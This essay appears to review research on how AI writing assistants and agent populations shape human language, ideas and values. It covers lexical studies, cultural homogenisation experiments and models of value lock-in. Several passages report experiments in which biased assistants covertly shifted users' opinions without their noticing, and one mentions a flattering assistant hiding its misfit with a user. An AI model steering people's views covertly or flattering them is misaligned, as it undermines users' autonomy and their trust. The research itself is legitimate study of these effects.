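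Farrell and colleagues point out that models are most accurate about whatever is common in their training data, which could make culture more uniform. As a remedy, they suggest building many models with different perspectives and having them debate one another. They also note that earlier technologies of this kind did not have fixed effects. Editors and libel laws tempered the effects of print, for example, but only because people worked hard to establish them.

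The article by Farrell and colleagues doesn't settle how models will behave once they do more than answer questions. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, accept that models are a cultural technology but point out that developers now build agents on top of them. They describe AI as both reflecting culture and changing it. The studies below mostly tested the kind of system Farrell and colleagues had in mind, which suggests text to a person who then decides whether to use it.

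### Words

In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) looked for words that AI favours. He cut news sentences from 2020–2021 in half, gave the first half of each to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, and compared the model's ending with the journalist's. In 100,000 English sentences, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists'. Similar verbs were among the words the model favoured in 24 of the 34 languages, and words for "innovative" or "groundbreaking" were in 18.

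Juzek then checked whether the 20 words that AI most overused in each language had become more common in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their use increased in 26 of the 34 languages and rose by an average of 15.1% across all 34. Use of comparison words, which AI and journalists used equally often, fell by 4.5%. Use of the overused words rose by 25.5% in English and 70.8% in German, but fell by 22% to 33% in Persian, Japanese and Korean.

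These figures don't show how much of the change AI caused. The set of news sites changes from year to year, and many of the words were already becoming slightly more common before ChatGPT. The average rise also falls to 9.9% when the count is widened to the top 50 words. Still, it would be an odd coincidence if journalists in so many countries had independently come to favor words the model tends to use.

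The favoured words probably come from the raters. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) cites work by Juzek and Ward, who concluded that tuning to raters' preferences is a likelier source of words such as "delve" than the original training text. If so, the preferences of a fairly small group of people may have changed how journalists write in other languages. A journalist who writes "emphasize" instead of "say" hasn't changed her values, but tuning could spread more important preferences in the same way.

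### Ideas

*Creative link between words and ideas weakening AI era* examines personal statements from 372,793 college applicants, written before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, applicants' vocabulary became more varied, but their ideas became more alike, both within each essay and between essays. In three controlled experiments, using AI had the same two effects. A researcher who measured only vocabulary could therefore conclude that AI was making people's writing more diverse.

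de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies of people who did creative work with AI. On average, AI made the results more similar to one another by a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.334). This is a small effect. If one drew a result at random from people who used AI and another from people who didn't, the first would be the more typical of its group about 59% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The effect was stronger when the task left little room for different answers.

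PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* reports that the effect also appeared outside the laboratory. De Rooij and Biskjaer compare it to fixation, in which seeing an example makes it harder to think of anything very different. A textbook example has the same effect, but only on that textbook's readers. Some of the studies also suggest that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using AI, though the researchers present this only as a possibility.

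### Cultural content

The best-known experiment on culture is more closely related to values. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in only one country. Everyone wrote about a favourite food, public figure and festival, then wrote to a boss asking for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 65 randomly chosen participants saw suggestions from GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing a key.

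| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of Indian and American essays (maximum 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy of a program guessing the writer's country, all tasks | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Accuracy of the same kind of program, leave request only | 82.9% | 60% |

When only the Indians had AI, their essays moved noticeably closer to those of unaided Americans. When only the Americans had it, their essays moved about half as far towards those of unaided Indians.

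The leave request is the most interesting case because it doesn't mention food or festivals. How someone asks a superior for a favour depends on what she thinks they owe each other, and Agarwal and colleagues chose the task to bring out such values. When people wrote with AI, the program did little better than chance. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain this, since AI reduced errors by a similar amount in both countries.

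Some Indian essays also lost detail. People who wrote about Diwali without AI often described its religious meaning and worship rituals, while one writer who had AI said they liked it "because of the lights and sweets". An American reader would understand the second description more easily but learn less about why the festival matters.

The study was small, and participants were paid two dollars to write at least 50 words per task, which gave them a reason to accept whatever the AI suggested. It also measured what people expressed rather than what they believed. All the participants filled in a survey of ten values after writing, and Indians and Americans still differed on eight of them. Agarwal and colleagues used the survey only to confirm that the two groups were culturally different, so it doesn't show whether 11 or 12 minutes of writing with AI changed anyone's values, though it would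 be surprising if it did.

### Whose outlook the models pass on

Before the experiment, Agarwal and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ordinary suggestions with those it gave when told to "Give American suggestions". It gave Western suggestions by default in both cases. Pizza and sushi were among its most common suggestions for a favourite food, and Christmas was among those for a favourite festival. But it switched to Indian suggestions when the writer had already typed something Indian. So it can help people who already have a clear idea of what to say, but it suggests Christmas to someone who pauses after typing "my favourite festival is".

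Psychologists and computer scientists at the University of Southern California argue that this is a general pattern. In a review whose abstract appears in beSpacific's *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, they say that language models reinforce dominant styles and marginalize other voices and ways of reasoning. Yalda Daryani, lead author of a second article from the university, told USC Dornsife that AI is now "actively shaping" culture as well as reflecting it. Both articles are opinion pieces that interpret other people's findings and contain no new measurements.

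A company's newer models may use much the same vocabulary as its older ones. Juzek compared the words GPT-4.1 mini tends to use with those of four older OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5, and found correlations of 0.86 to 0.96. The correlation was 0.85 with Anthropic's Claude Haiku, but only 0.46 with Google's Gemini. Vocabulary alone can't show whether values follow the same pattern. If they do, it would matter more which company's model people use than which year's, and a country would be exposed to more variety if its people used models from several companies instead of one.

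Newer models have since replaced all of these, and developers could have changed the defaults in either direction. The figures for Indian and American essays therefore describe GPT-4o, not the models people write with today.

### Opinions

Unlike the experiments above, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested AI with a particular aim. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant, based on GPT-3, that was set to argue for one side. People with an assistant were twice as likely as those without one to write a paragraph agreeing with its side, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Their answers to a survey afterwards also moved towards that side, and most of them didn't notice the assistant's bias.

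*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by members of the same Cornell group, with 2,582 people in total. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. The effect was weaker in a third group, who only read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, so the information in the suggestions doesn't fully explain the change. The 30% or so who never accepted a suggestion also shifted towards the assistant's position.

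In the other experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before having each person write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, which was conservative on some topics and liberal on others. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards made no difference.

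The failure of the warnings suggests that knowing about the danger may not be enough for people to protect themselves. It may also be a clue to how the effect works. People who have just written a paragraph in favour of a policy may infer from it that they support the policy, or may adjust their opinion to avoid feeling inconsistent. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish these explanations. *Reactive Writers* (2026), based on 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions, suggests another contributing cause, which is that people writing with AI spend their effort reacting to suggestions and don't notice the influence.

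People also defer to AI when it openly disagrees with them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI system's answer. They changed their own answer 32.72% of the time when the system disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. The system was biased, but participants had heard only that it was trained for the task, so trusting it was partly sensible. Judging faces isn't a matter of values, but people may be at least as ready to defer on a moral question that confuses them.

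Conversation can be even more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A donation is better evidence than a survey answer because it costs money. But someone who already values helping others can be persuaded to donate without her values changing.

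How long do these changes last? In 2023 the Cornell group said it was looking into this. Three years later, Dolan still lists it as unknown, because the experiments measured opinions soon after people finished writing. The answer matters more than the size of the first effect. Suppose that writing with a biased assistant moves someone by 0.1 points each month, and that a share r of the accumulated change survives until the next month. The total change then approaches

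0.1 / (1 − r)

If a tenth survives, the total never gets much above 0.11 points, however many years the person uses the assistant. If nine-tenths survives, it approaches one point. Kiley and Vaisey's panels suggest that the first case is more common, since most adults' answers returned to a settled level after a disturbance. But their participants met many influences that partly cancelled out, whereas an assistant may push in the same direction every day.

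### When people say what AI wrote

The values people express can change before the values they hold. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), a study of 1,501 British adults, found that people edited AI-written paragraphs stating their own opinions only 23% of the time. Some of the unedited paragraphs were presumably accurate, but others may have been a little more polite or certain than the person was.

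Readers can't tell whether a view expressed with AI's help is what the writer actually thinks. If ten members of a village council each let AI soften what they write about a strict rule, all ten may conclude that the others no longer care much about it. They may then stop enforcing it, although none of them has changed their mind. The opposite could happen if AI made people sound stricter than they are. Experiments that test only whether writers change their own opinions would not detect these effects.

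### Reasons to doubt that everything is converging

The clearest case of AI adding variety comes from Go. Brinkmann and colleagues describe research that used a program stronger than any human to rate professional players' moves. The quality of the moves hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose quickly after the AI program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Players learned some of AlphaGo's strategies. They also saw from its play that centuries of tradition had left good options unexplored, and they began to make moves that neither earlier players nor AlphaGo had made.

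A chatbot might show someone a way of life that nobody around her had considered, much as AlphaGo showed Go players new moves. But a Go player finds out within hours whether a new move works, while a person who tries out a new view of marriage may not find out for decades. AlphaGo also went beyond human play because it could practise against itself with a clear measure of winning. Values have no such measure, so a language model is less likely to go beyond what people have already written.

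People also react against AI's habits once they recognise them. Juzek cites studies showing that the most conspicuous AI words may become less common after public attention, much as parents avoid the most popular baby names, though less obvious words keep spreading. This suggests that people will resist influences they notice, such as an overused word, but continue to absorb subtler ones, such as the warmth or caution with which AI discusses a subject. Juzek also mentions a study of English news that found more AI-style vocabulary but no clear evidence that articles were becoming more alike.

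AI can help small cultures as well as dilute them. Brinkmann and colleagues note that people have used language models to revive languages close to extinction, but that the models work badly for languages with little written material, so the communities that most need this help may get the least from it. AI can also help people develop interests that nobody nearby shares, which might make them less like their neighbours. A study that compares strangers' essays can't detect that kind of variety if it assigns them all the same topic.

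### From opinions over days to values over years

People can change their opinion about fracking when they learn something about water supplies and still care about the same things as before, so a change of opinion isn't necessarily a change in values. The studies of text are even less direct evidence about values because they don't measure what anyone believes. Most of the evidence concerns what people wrote or said within days or weeks of using AI, so it can't show whether their children will care about different things.

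Existing surveys can't yet show how AI is affecting people's values. The data in the analysis that found countries moving apart end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. The World Values Survey's 2024–2026 round will provide the first comparison across many countries since then, but AI's effect will be hard to isolate because the people and countries that use AI most also differ in wealth, age and education. Guilbeault and colleagues argue that AI is making it easier to describe a culture's present state but harder to predict where it will go, because the tools that describe it are now also changing it. Agarwal and colleagues, for instance, used an OpenAI model to measure the similarity of essays that another OpenAI model had helped to write.

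The village trial proposed earlier would compare people who get AI with people who don't. It is too late to do that in most rich countries, but researchers could still vary which kind of AI people get. They could offer free subscriptions to adults in India and the United States and randomly assign each person one of three assistants for five years. The first would be an ordinary commercial assistant. The second would use the same model but draw on local examples and set out several views before suggesting any wording. The third would only correct spelling and grammar. Participants would all know that the assistants differed, and none would get one designed to mislead them.

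Once a year, with no AI present, an interviewer would ask participants questions from the World Values Survey and have them choose between two good things, such as a job abroad and living near their parents. Participants would also write a page unaided, so that researchers could see whether style, ideas and values changed together or separately. Each participant would name a friend or relative who had agreed to answer the same questions, which would show whether new values spread to people who had never used the assistant.

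The trial would have to be large because values change slowly. The average ten-year change in Lersch's panels was 0.07 standard deviations. To detect a difference that small between users of two assistants, researchers would need about 3,200 people per group to stay until the end, or fewer if they adjusted for people's initial answers. A sample that size would also let them detect a fall of about 5% in the spread of people's answers, which would directly test whether AI makes people's values more alike. After five years, participants could use whatever they liked, and the interviews would continue for another five. If the groups still differed at the end, it would be hard to argue that AI had only changed what people write.

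Some participants would use other AI systems at work or on their phones, which would make the groups more alike and hide part of any effect. A cheaper study could run alongside the trial, using changes that companies make anyway. When a developer changes how its assistant talks about religion or family, millions of people get the new version at once, while users of rival assistants don't. Researchers could interview both sets of users before and after the change and compare how their answers shifted. They would need to know which assistant each person had been using.

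## Whether values freeze, merge or scatter when AI passes them on

To explore where decades of AI use might lead, researchers have used models made of equations or of AI agents that talk to one another. In some models, people's values change more slowly than they otherwise would. In others, people grow more alike or separate into groups that hardly influence one another.

### An assistant that remembers who its user was

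Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), all at Google DeepMind, model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. V stands for a person's values, and M for the assistant's estimate of them, which it builds from past conversations. E stands for the values that would serve the person best under present social conditions, and it changes as those conditions change.

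Four forces act on a person's values, V, at every step. People explore at random, and they drift towards the average of their friends' values. They also learn from experience, which pulls V towards E with strength w. Finally, the assistant pulls V towards M with strength α, because its advice suits the person it remembers. Suppose a woman who has always put her career first has a child and begins to care more about being at home. An assistant that still plans her weeks around promotion will make that change a little harder. But the assistant also keeps learning about her, so M moves towards V at rate λ.

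To see how far people fall behind, leave out friends and random exploration, and let E move at a constant speed v. Then

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

After a while V, M and E all move at speed v. From the second equation, the assistant must then be v/λ behind its user. Putting M − V = −v/λ into the first equation gives

E − V = (α + λ)/(λw) × v

Without AI influence (α = 0), the lag is v/w, as in the basic moving-target model, except that people's own learning takes the place of selection. The assistant multiplies that lag by 1 + α/λ. The table uses the paper's default, w = 0.05. Its last column, calculated from the same two equations, gives the time people need to close half the gap if E jumps and then stays constant.

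| AI influence (α) | Assistant's learning rate (λ) | Lag behind a steadily moving E | Steps to close half the gap after a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 20v | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40v | 25 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 100v | 66 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 36v | 25 |

An assistant's strong influence does most harm when the assistant learns slowly. In simulations by Tomašev and colleagues, recovery times rose sharply when the strength of influence (α) was above 0.25 and the assistant's learning rate (λ) was below 0.1. In one run with an extreme jump, people with α = 0.1 soon recovered, while people with α = 0.5 were still badly adapted when the run ended 120 steps later. At the default settings, the equations leave about 37% of the gap at that point for the second group and 6% for the first. The gap would keep shrinking, however, as an appendix to the paper proves that in the basic model the effects of any single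 shock die away for all positive parameter values. So what the paper calls lock-in is slow recovery, a much weaker effect than a regime using AGI to keep its values permanently.

People might not notice that they were falling behind. The model assumes that they use an assistant less when its picture of them seems out of date, but under steady change that picture is always v/λ behind them, however strongly the assistant influences them. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.4 adds 60v to their lag behind E without widening the gap they could detect. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap", and add that a flattering assistant could hide even the detectable gap. The lag also grows if the assistant filters what people learn from experience. If half of it reaches them through the assistant's old picture of their values, the default lag rises from 40v to 90v.

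In this model, slow change harms people with assistants only mildly, far less than a sudden upheaval does. At the default speed of v = 0.002 per step, a lag of 40v is 0.08 and a lag of 100v is 0.2, on scales that run from −1 to 1. The paper has a formula for how well people's values serve them. A lag of 0.08 lowers the result by about 1% of the maximum, and a lag of 0.2 lowers it by about 8%. A sudden jump of 0.8, the size used in several of the simulations, would lower it by 72% at first.

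### Merging, splitting and slower institutions

Now suppose that conditions stand still but differ between two groups, so that the best values are +1 for one group and −1 for the other. If contact pulls each group towards the other with strength s, the first group settles at

w/(w + 2s)

and the second at the mirror image. With w = 0.05 and little contact (s = 0.005), the groups settle at about 0.83 and −0.83. With ten times as much contact they settle at 0.33 and −0.33, which suits neither of them. AI has no effect on this result. Once people's values stop moving, M catches up with V and the assistant's pull disappears.

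The pull doesn't disappear if assistants also carry values that their developer has chosen. Let the developer draw M towards a fixed point midway between the groups with strength c. The first group then settles at

w/(w + 2s + αc/(λ + c))

If the groups have no contact at all and α, λ and c are each 0.1, they end up at 0.5 and −0.5. Raising α to 0.4 brings them to 0.2 and −0.2. Two peoples who never meet can therefore become more alike because they use the same assistant. The co-writing experiments resemble this version of the model more than the basic one, since participants moved towards a position that someone else had given the assistant, not towards their own past views. Tomašev and colleagues similarly find that when assistants learn from one another, users with no other connection become more alike.

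People's values can also scatter. Another of the paper's simulations has ten groups, each with its own E. If friendships are random, the groups blend into one. If people instead drop their friends every ten steps and reconnect with the ten people whose values are closest to their own, they sort themselves into distinct clusters. The assistants work the same way in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from whom people listen to.

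So far E has moved independently of what people think. In practice laws and institutions partly follow opinion, as when a parliament changes the divorce law after most voters already accept divorce. If E moves towards the population's average values with strength κ, its speed falls from v to

v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

When κ equals w and AI has no influence, conditions change at half their original speed. They change at a third of it with α = λ = 0.1, and at a sixth with α = 0.4. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation", because assistants hold people back and people then hold institutions back. But the lag between people and institutions also shrinks in the same equations, from 20v, 40v and 100v in the three cases to about 10v, 13v and 17v. Whether the slowdown is stagnation or a tolerable pace depends on whether the change was worth having.

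### Persistence as error

The model can't be used to answer that question, because it defines E as the right target. Anyone who keeps a value after conditions stop rewarding it counts as maladapted. Suppose a government starts to reward people for informing on their neighbours. E then moves towards disloyalty, and an assistant that slowed its users' adjustment would be helping them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention the erosion of human rights protections as a change that people might want to resist. Their result that more AI influence always means more error therefore holds only for changes that people should adapt to.

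The paper's proposed remedy has the same weakness. Under it, α would fall whenever a user was far from E and rise again once she had caught up. In a simulation, this let users move away from their old values, but M stayed near those values and pulled users partly back when α recovered. Raising λ during the upheaval solved that problem. Either change would require the assistant to estimate how far its user was from E, and the paper accepts that this would need a proxy. Whoever chose the proxy would be choosing which way people's values should go. A permanently high λ would avoid the difficulty, since an assistant can keep up with its user without estimating E, but very fast updating could make its behaviour unstable.

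Nobody has measured α, λ or w for any real value, and the model's steps have no fixed length, so 66 steps could be about 15 months if each is a week or most of a lifetime if each is a year. The simulation also has no births or deaths, so it leaves out cohort replacement, which produced most of the change in British attitudes to premarital sex. A child has no decades of old conversations for her assistant to reinforce, so on the basic model AI would do little to slow change between generations, unless the assistant came with the developer's values.

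### A loop between models and their users

A different kind of freezing could happen if language models learn opinions from their users and repeat them back. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes users trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user has her own evidence and also hears the model's view, which she takes to be independent. But the model learned partly from her, so she counts her own evidence twice. The model then learns from her inflated confidence, and the error repeats.

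Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to miss the truth if

number of users × model's trust in each user × users' trust in the model > 1

where a trust of 1 means treating someone's view as no less reliable than one's own. At or below that threshold the group finds the truth. With 100 users, a trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to cause lock-in, which makes the danger look hard to avoid. The result depends, however, on the model becoming more confident as it hears from more people. If it merely averaged its 100 users, giving each a weight of 1/100, lock-in would require users to trust it more than they trust themselves. A footnote in the paper makes a related point, that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group gets larger.

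This theorem also concerns questions that have a right answer. If a question of value has none, the loop could still make people agree and feel confident, but their view would be neither right nor wrong.

Qiu and colleagues simulated the loop in ordinary language by having OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano play both 100 people and the authority they consulted. One topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a justice of the US Supreme Court, had failed her own ideals by not retiring in time. The simulated people began in two camps, with an average near 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and after 200 rounds almost all of them were near 0.9. The other three topics also ended near one extreme or the other. Some convergence was to be expected, since the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority. The move to an extreme is more surprising, because plain averaging would have left the group near 0.5.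 Something in how this particular model summarises or revises opinions probably caused it.

The paper's evidence from real people comes from WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts people mentioned and picked out the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They measured how varied these concepts were and checked whether the trend in variety bent downwards when the site switched to a newer version of a model.

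The results were mixed. Over the year, the variety of value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three version changes, though other measures gave no clear result for the last one. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and neither was on the main measure. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't yet certain why the drops occurred. A new version may be better at some tasks, which would change what people ask it to do. The data also record what people brought up, and people can ask about fewer moral topics without changing their views on any of them.

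### When the easiest way to use AI reduces variety

People may also choose ways of using AI that suit each of them but leave the group with less variety. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, compare people who use AI as a complement, asking for suggestions but doing the work themselves, with people who use it as a substitute and let it do most of the work. In their model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most fall short, but a few happen to do better than the person they copied, and the next generation copies them. Both uses of AI reduce how far learners fall short on average and how much their results vary, and using AI as a substitute reduces both more.

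The effect is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose 1,000 learners typically fall 5 points short of the best person, with a spread of 1 on the paper's scale. Following one of its examples, let the complement reduce the shortfall by 20% and the spread by 5%, while the substitute halves both. After one generation:

| | Average learner, compared with the old best | Best learner, compared with the old best |
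|---|---|---|
| No AI | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| AI as complement | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| AI as substitute | −2.2 | +1.2 |

The substitute gives the average person the best result, so people who compare themselves with their neighbours will adopt it. But the group advances only as fast as its best learners, who advance fastest with the complement. In a run of the model that began with 10% of people using AI in one way or the other, the population with the complement overtook the population with the substitute after 18 generations.

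When everyone can copy everyone, the substitute always wins, because its users look more skilled at any given moment. Zhong and colleagues then divide people into groups whose members mostly copy each other. Groups that use the complement have time to pull ahead before the substitute reaches them, and outsiders start to copy them. This process, called cultural group selection, needs strong boundaries between groups. In one example with three groups, the complement won when people looked within their own group for someone to copy 85% of the time. In a wider set of runs, it won reliably only when they did so more than about 90% of the time.

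This argument is simpler for skill than it would be for values, because the model ranks musicians only by skill, while there is no agreed scale for ranking ways of life. But with values too, individuals have little reason to protect variety that benefits everyone later. Zhong and colleagues also admit that their basic model of skill lacks strong empirical support, and that they assume everyone uses the same general AI system.

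That last assumption matters for their remedy, which is to preserve boundaries between organisations and train many different models. Boundaries between people would protect less variety if the groups on both sides used the same assistant. In Tomašev and colleagues' version with developer-set values, groups became more alike even with no contact between them. For separate communities to keep values varied, as Hanson hopes, they would therefore also need to use different AI systems.

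### What populations of AI agents do

AI agents increasingly deal with one another directly, so they may develop conventions of their own. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested this with a naming game. Two agents at a time each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining points if their letters matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters. Although the agents weren't told they belonged to a group, groups of 24 settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four language models tested, and groups of 200 also reached agreement.

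Some letters won far more often than others, even when no agent had preferred them at the start. Agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1, given only the letters Q and M, began by picking each about half the time. Agents that had played M and then Q, without matching their partner either time, chose M next in 85% of cases. Agents that had failed with Q and then M chose Q next in only 45%. This asymmetry was enough to tip whole groups towards M. Testing agents one at a time, with no history, would not have revealed the bias.

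Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents, which always used the rival letter. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% can overturn a convention, and theoretical models put the figure between 10% and 40%. Among AI agents, it ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the language model and on which letter the group already used. In one case, the group abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. An AI population's conventions can therefore be very easy or very hard to overturn, and the human figure doesn't predict which.

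These were older models choosing between meaningless letters. Agents trained to refuse cruelty wouldn't necessarily accept it as readily as these models switched from Q to M. The models also met at random, whereas *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) cites earlier work in which well-connected members of a network did most to spread conventions. *Indirect tipping* (2026) reports that the outcome becomes more predictable as AI populations grow from 100 to 10,000 agents. Chance should therefore matter less in large populations, as in the neutral model, but any built-in bias would still matter.

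Earlier work looked at cooperation, which is closer to a value. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a game in which one agent gives up some of its resources and another receives twice as much. No pair met more than once, so an agent could benefit from generosity only through its reputation. After 12 rounds, the six agents with the most resources survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative and punished those who took without giving in increasingly elaborate ways. Agents running on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash made little progress, and those running on OpenAI's GPT-4o grew more distrustful. Results also varied a good deal between runs of the same model, depending on the strategies the first generation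 wrote.

Newer models have replaced all three, so the ranking is out of date. The experiment also did not show why the strategies changed. Selection may have favoured cooperation, or Claude may have tended to write more cooperative strategies each time it was asked, regardless of which agents had survived. The second process would be closer to an attractor than to selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this with a neutral condition, in which agents' instructions still change between generations but success doesn't affect which ones survive. Any change that also appears in this condition can't be due to selection. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) similarly removes rewards from the naming game and uses made-up labels, in groups of 2 to 32 agents.

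*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gives a reason not to use language-model agents as stand-ins for people when simulating how societies change over centuries. The study gave agents value profiles from the World Values Survey and had them hold discussions. The agents often failed to express their assigned values from the outset, then changed comparatively little. Someone who looked only at the small changes might wrongly conclude that the agents had kept their assigned values. Another language model judged which values the agents were expressing, and its judgements agreed only moderately with those of human raters, so the exact figures are uncertain.

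### Measurements that would choose between the models

Each outcome would produce a different pattern in surveys. If assistants keep people close to their past values, average values should change more slowly while the differences between people survive. If developers' values move everyone towards the same values, differences should shrink even between people who have no contact. If people regroup with those who already agree with them, differences should shrink within groups and grow between them. Other causes could produce any of these patterns, so researchers would also need experiments that change one step in the transmission of values at a time.

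The influence of an assistant's memory is probably the easiest to test. A company could clear the assistant's memories for a randomly chosen half of consenting users every month and leave the rest alone. Researchers would then compare how quickly the two groups revised their values after a large change in their lives, such as emigrating or having a child. If people whose assistants kept their memories changed no more slowly than the others, α would be close to zero for those values, and there would be little for the basic model of Tomašev and colleagues to explain. To detect a developer's influence, researchers could pick questions on which a person's current view lay between her earlier answer and the assistant's usual answer, and see which one she moved toward.

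Testing the feedback loop requires a different comparison. Qiu and colleagues suggest that companies run randomised trials, or that outside researchers use a browser extension to alter what a chatbot shows. A company could also train two versions of a model that differed only in whether their data included recent conversations with users, then assign people to one or the other. If variety fell equally in both groups, AI might still be making people more alike, but not by repeating their own opinions back to them. To test the argument about complements and substitutes, researchers would need to record how people use AI, how varied their work is, and whether they copy colleagues or strangers.

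Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, ask how to connect short experiments like these with long-run change in mixed populations of people and AI. They point out that most existing models treat artificial agents as independent, although one company's agents may act together. A thousand such agents could behave like a committed minority, so experiments should vary both the number of AI members in a group and whether they act as a bloc.

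Researchers would also have to ask people what they expect of one another. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that shared behaviour in a population of AI agents doesn't by itself show that the agents have a norm, since they may not expect that behaviour of one another. Likewise, if people in a mixed group start to follow a convention that AI agents introduced, they may have come to expect it of each other, or they may only be going along with the software. Researchers could help tell these apart by removing the agents and checking whether people still expect each other to follow the convention and still object when someone breaks it.
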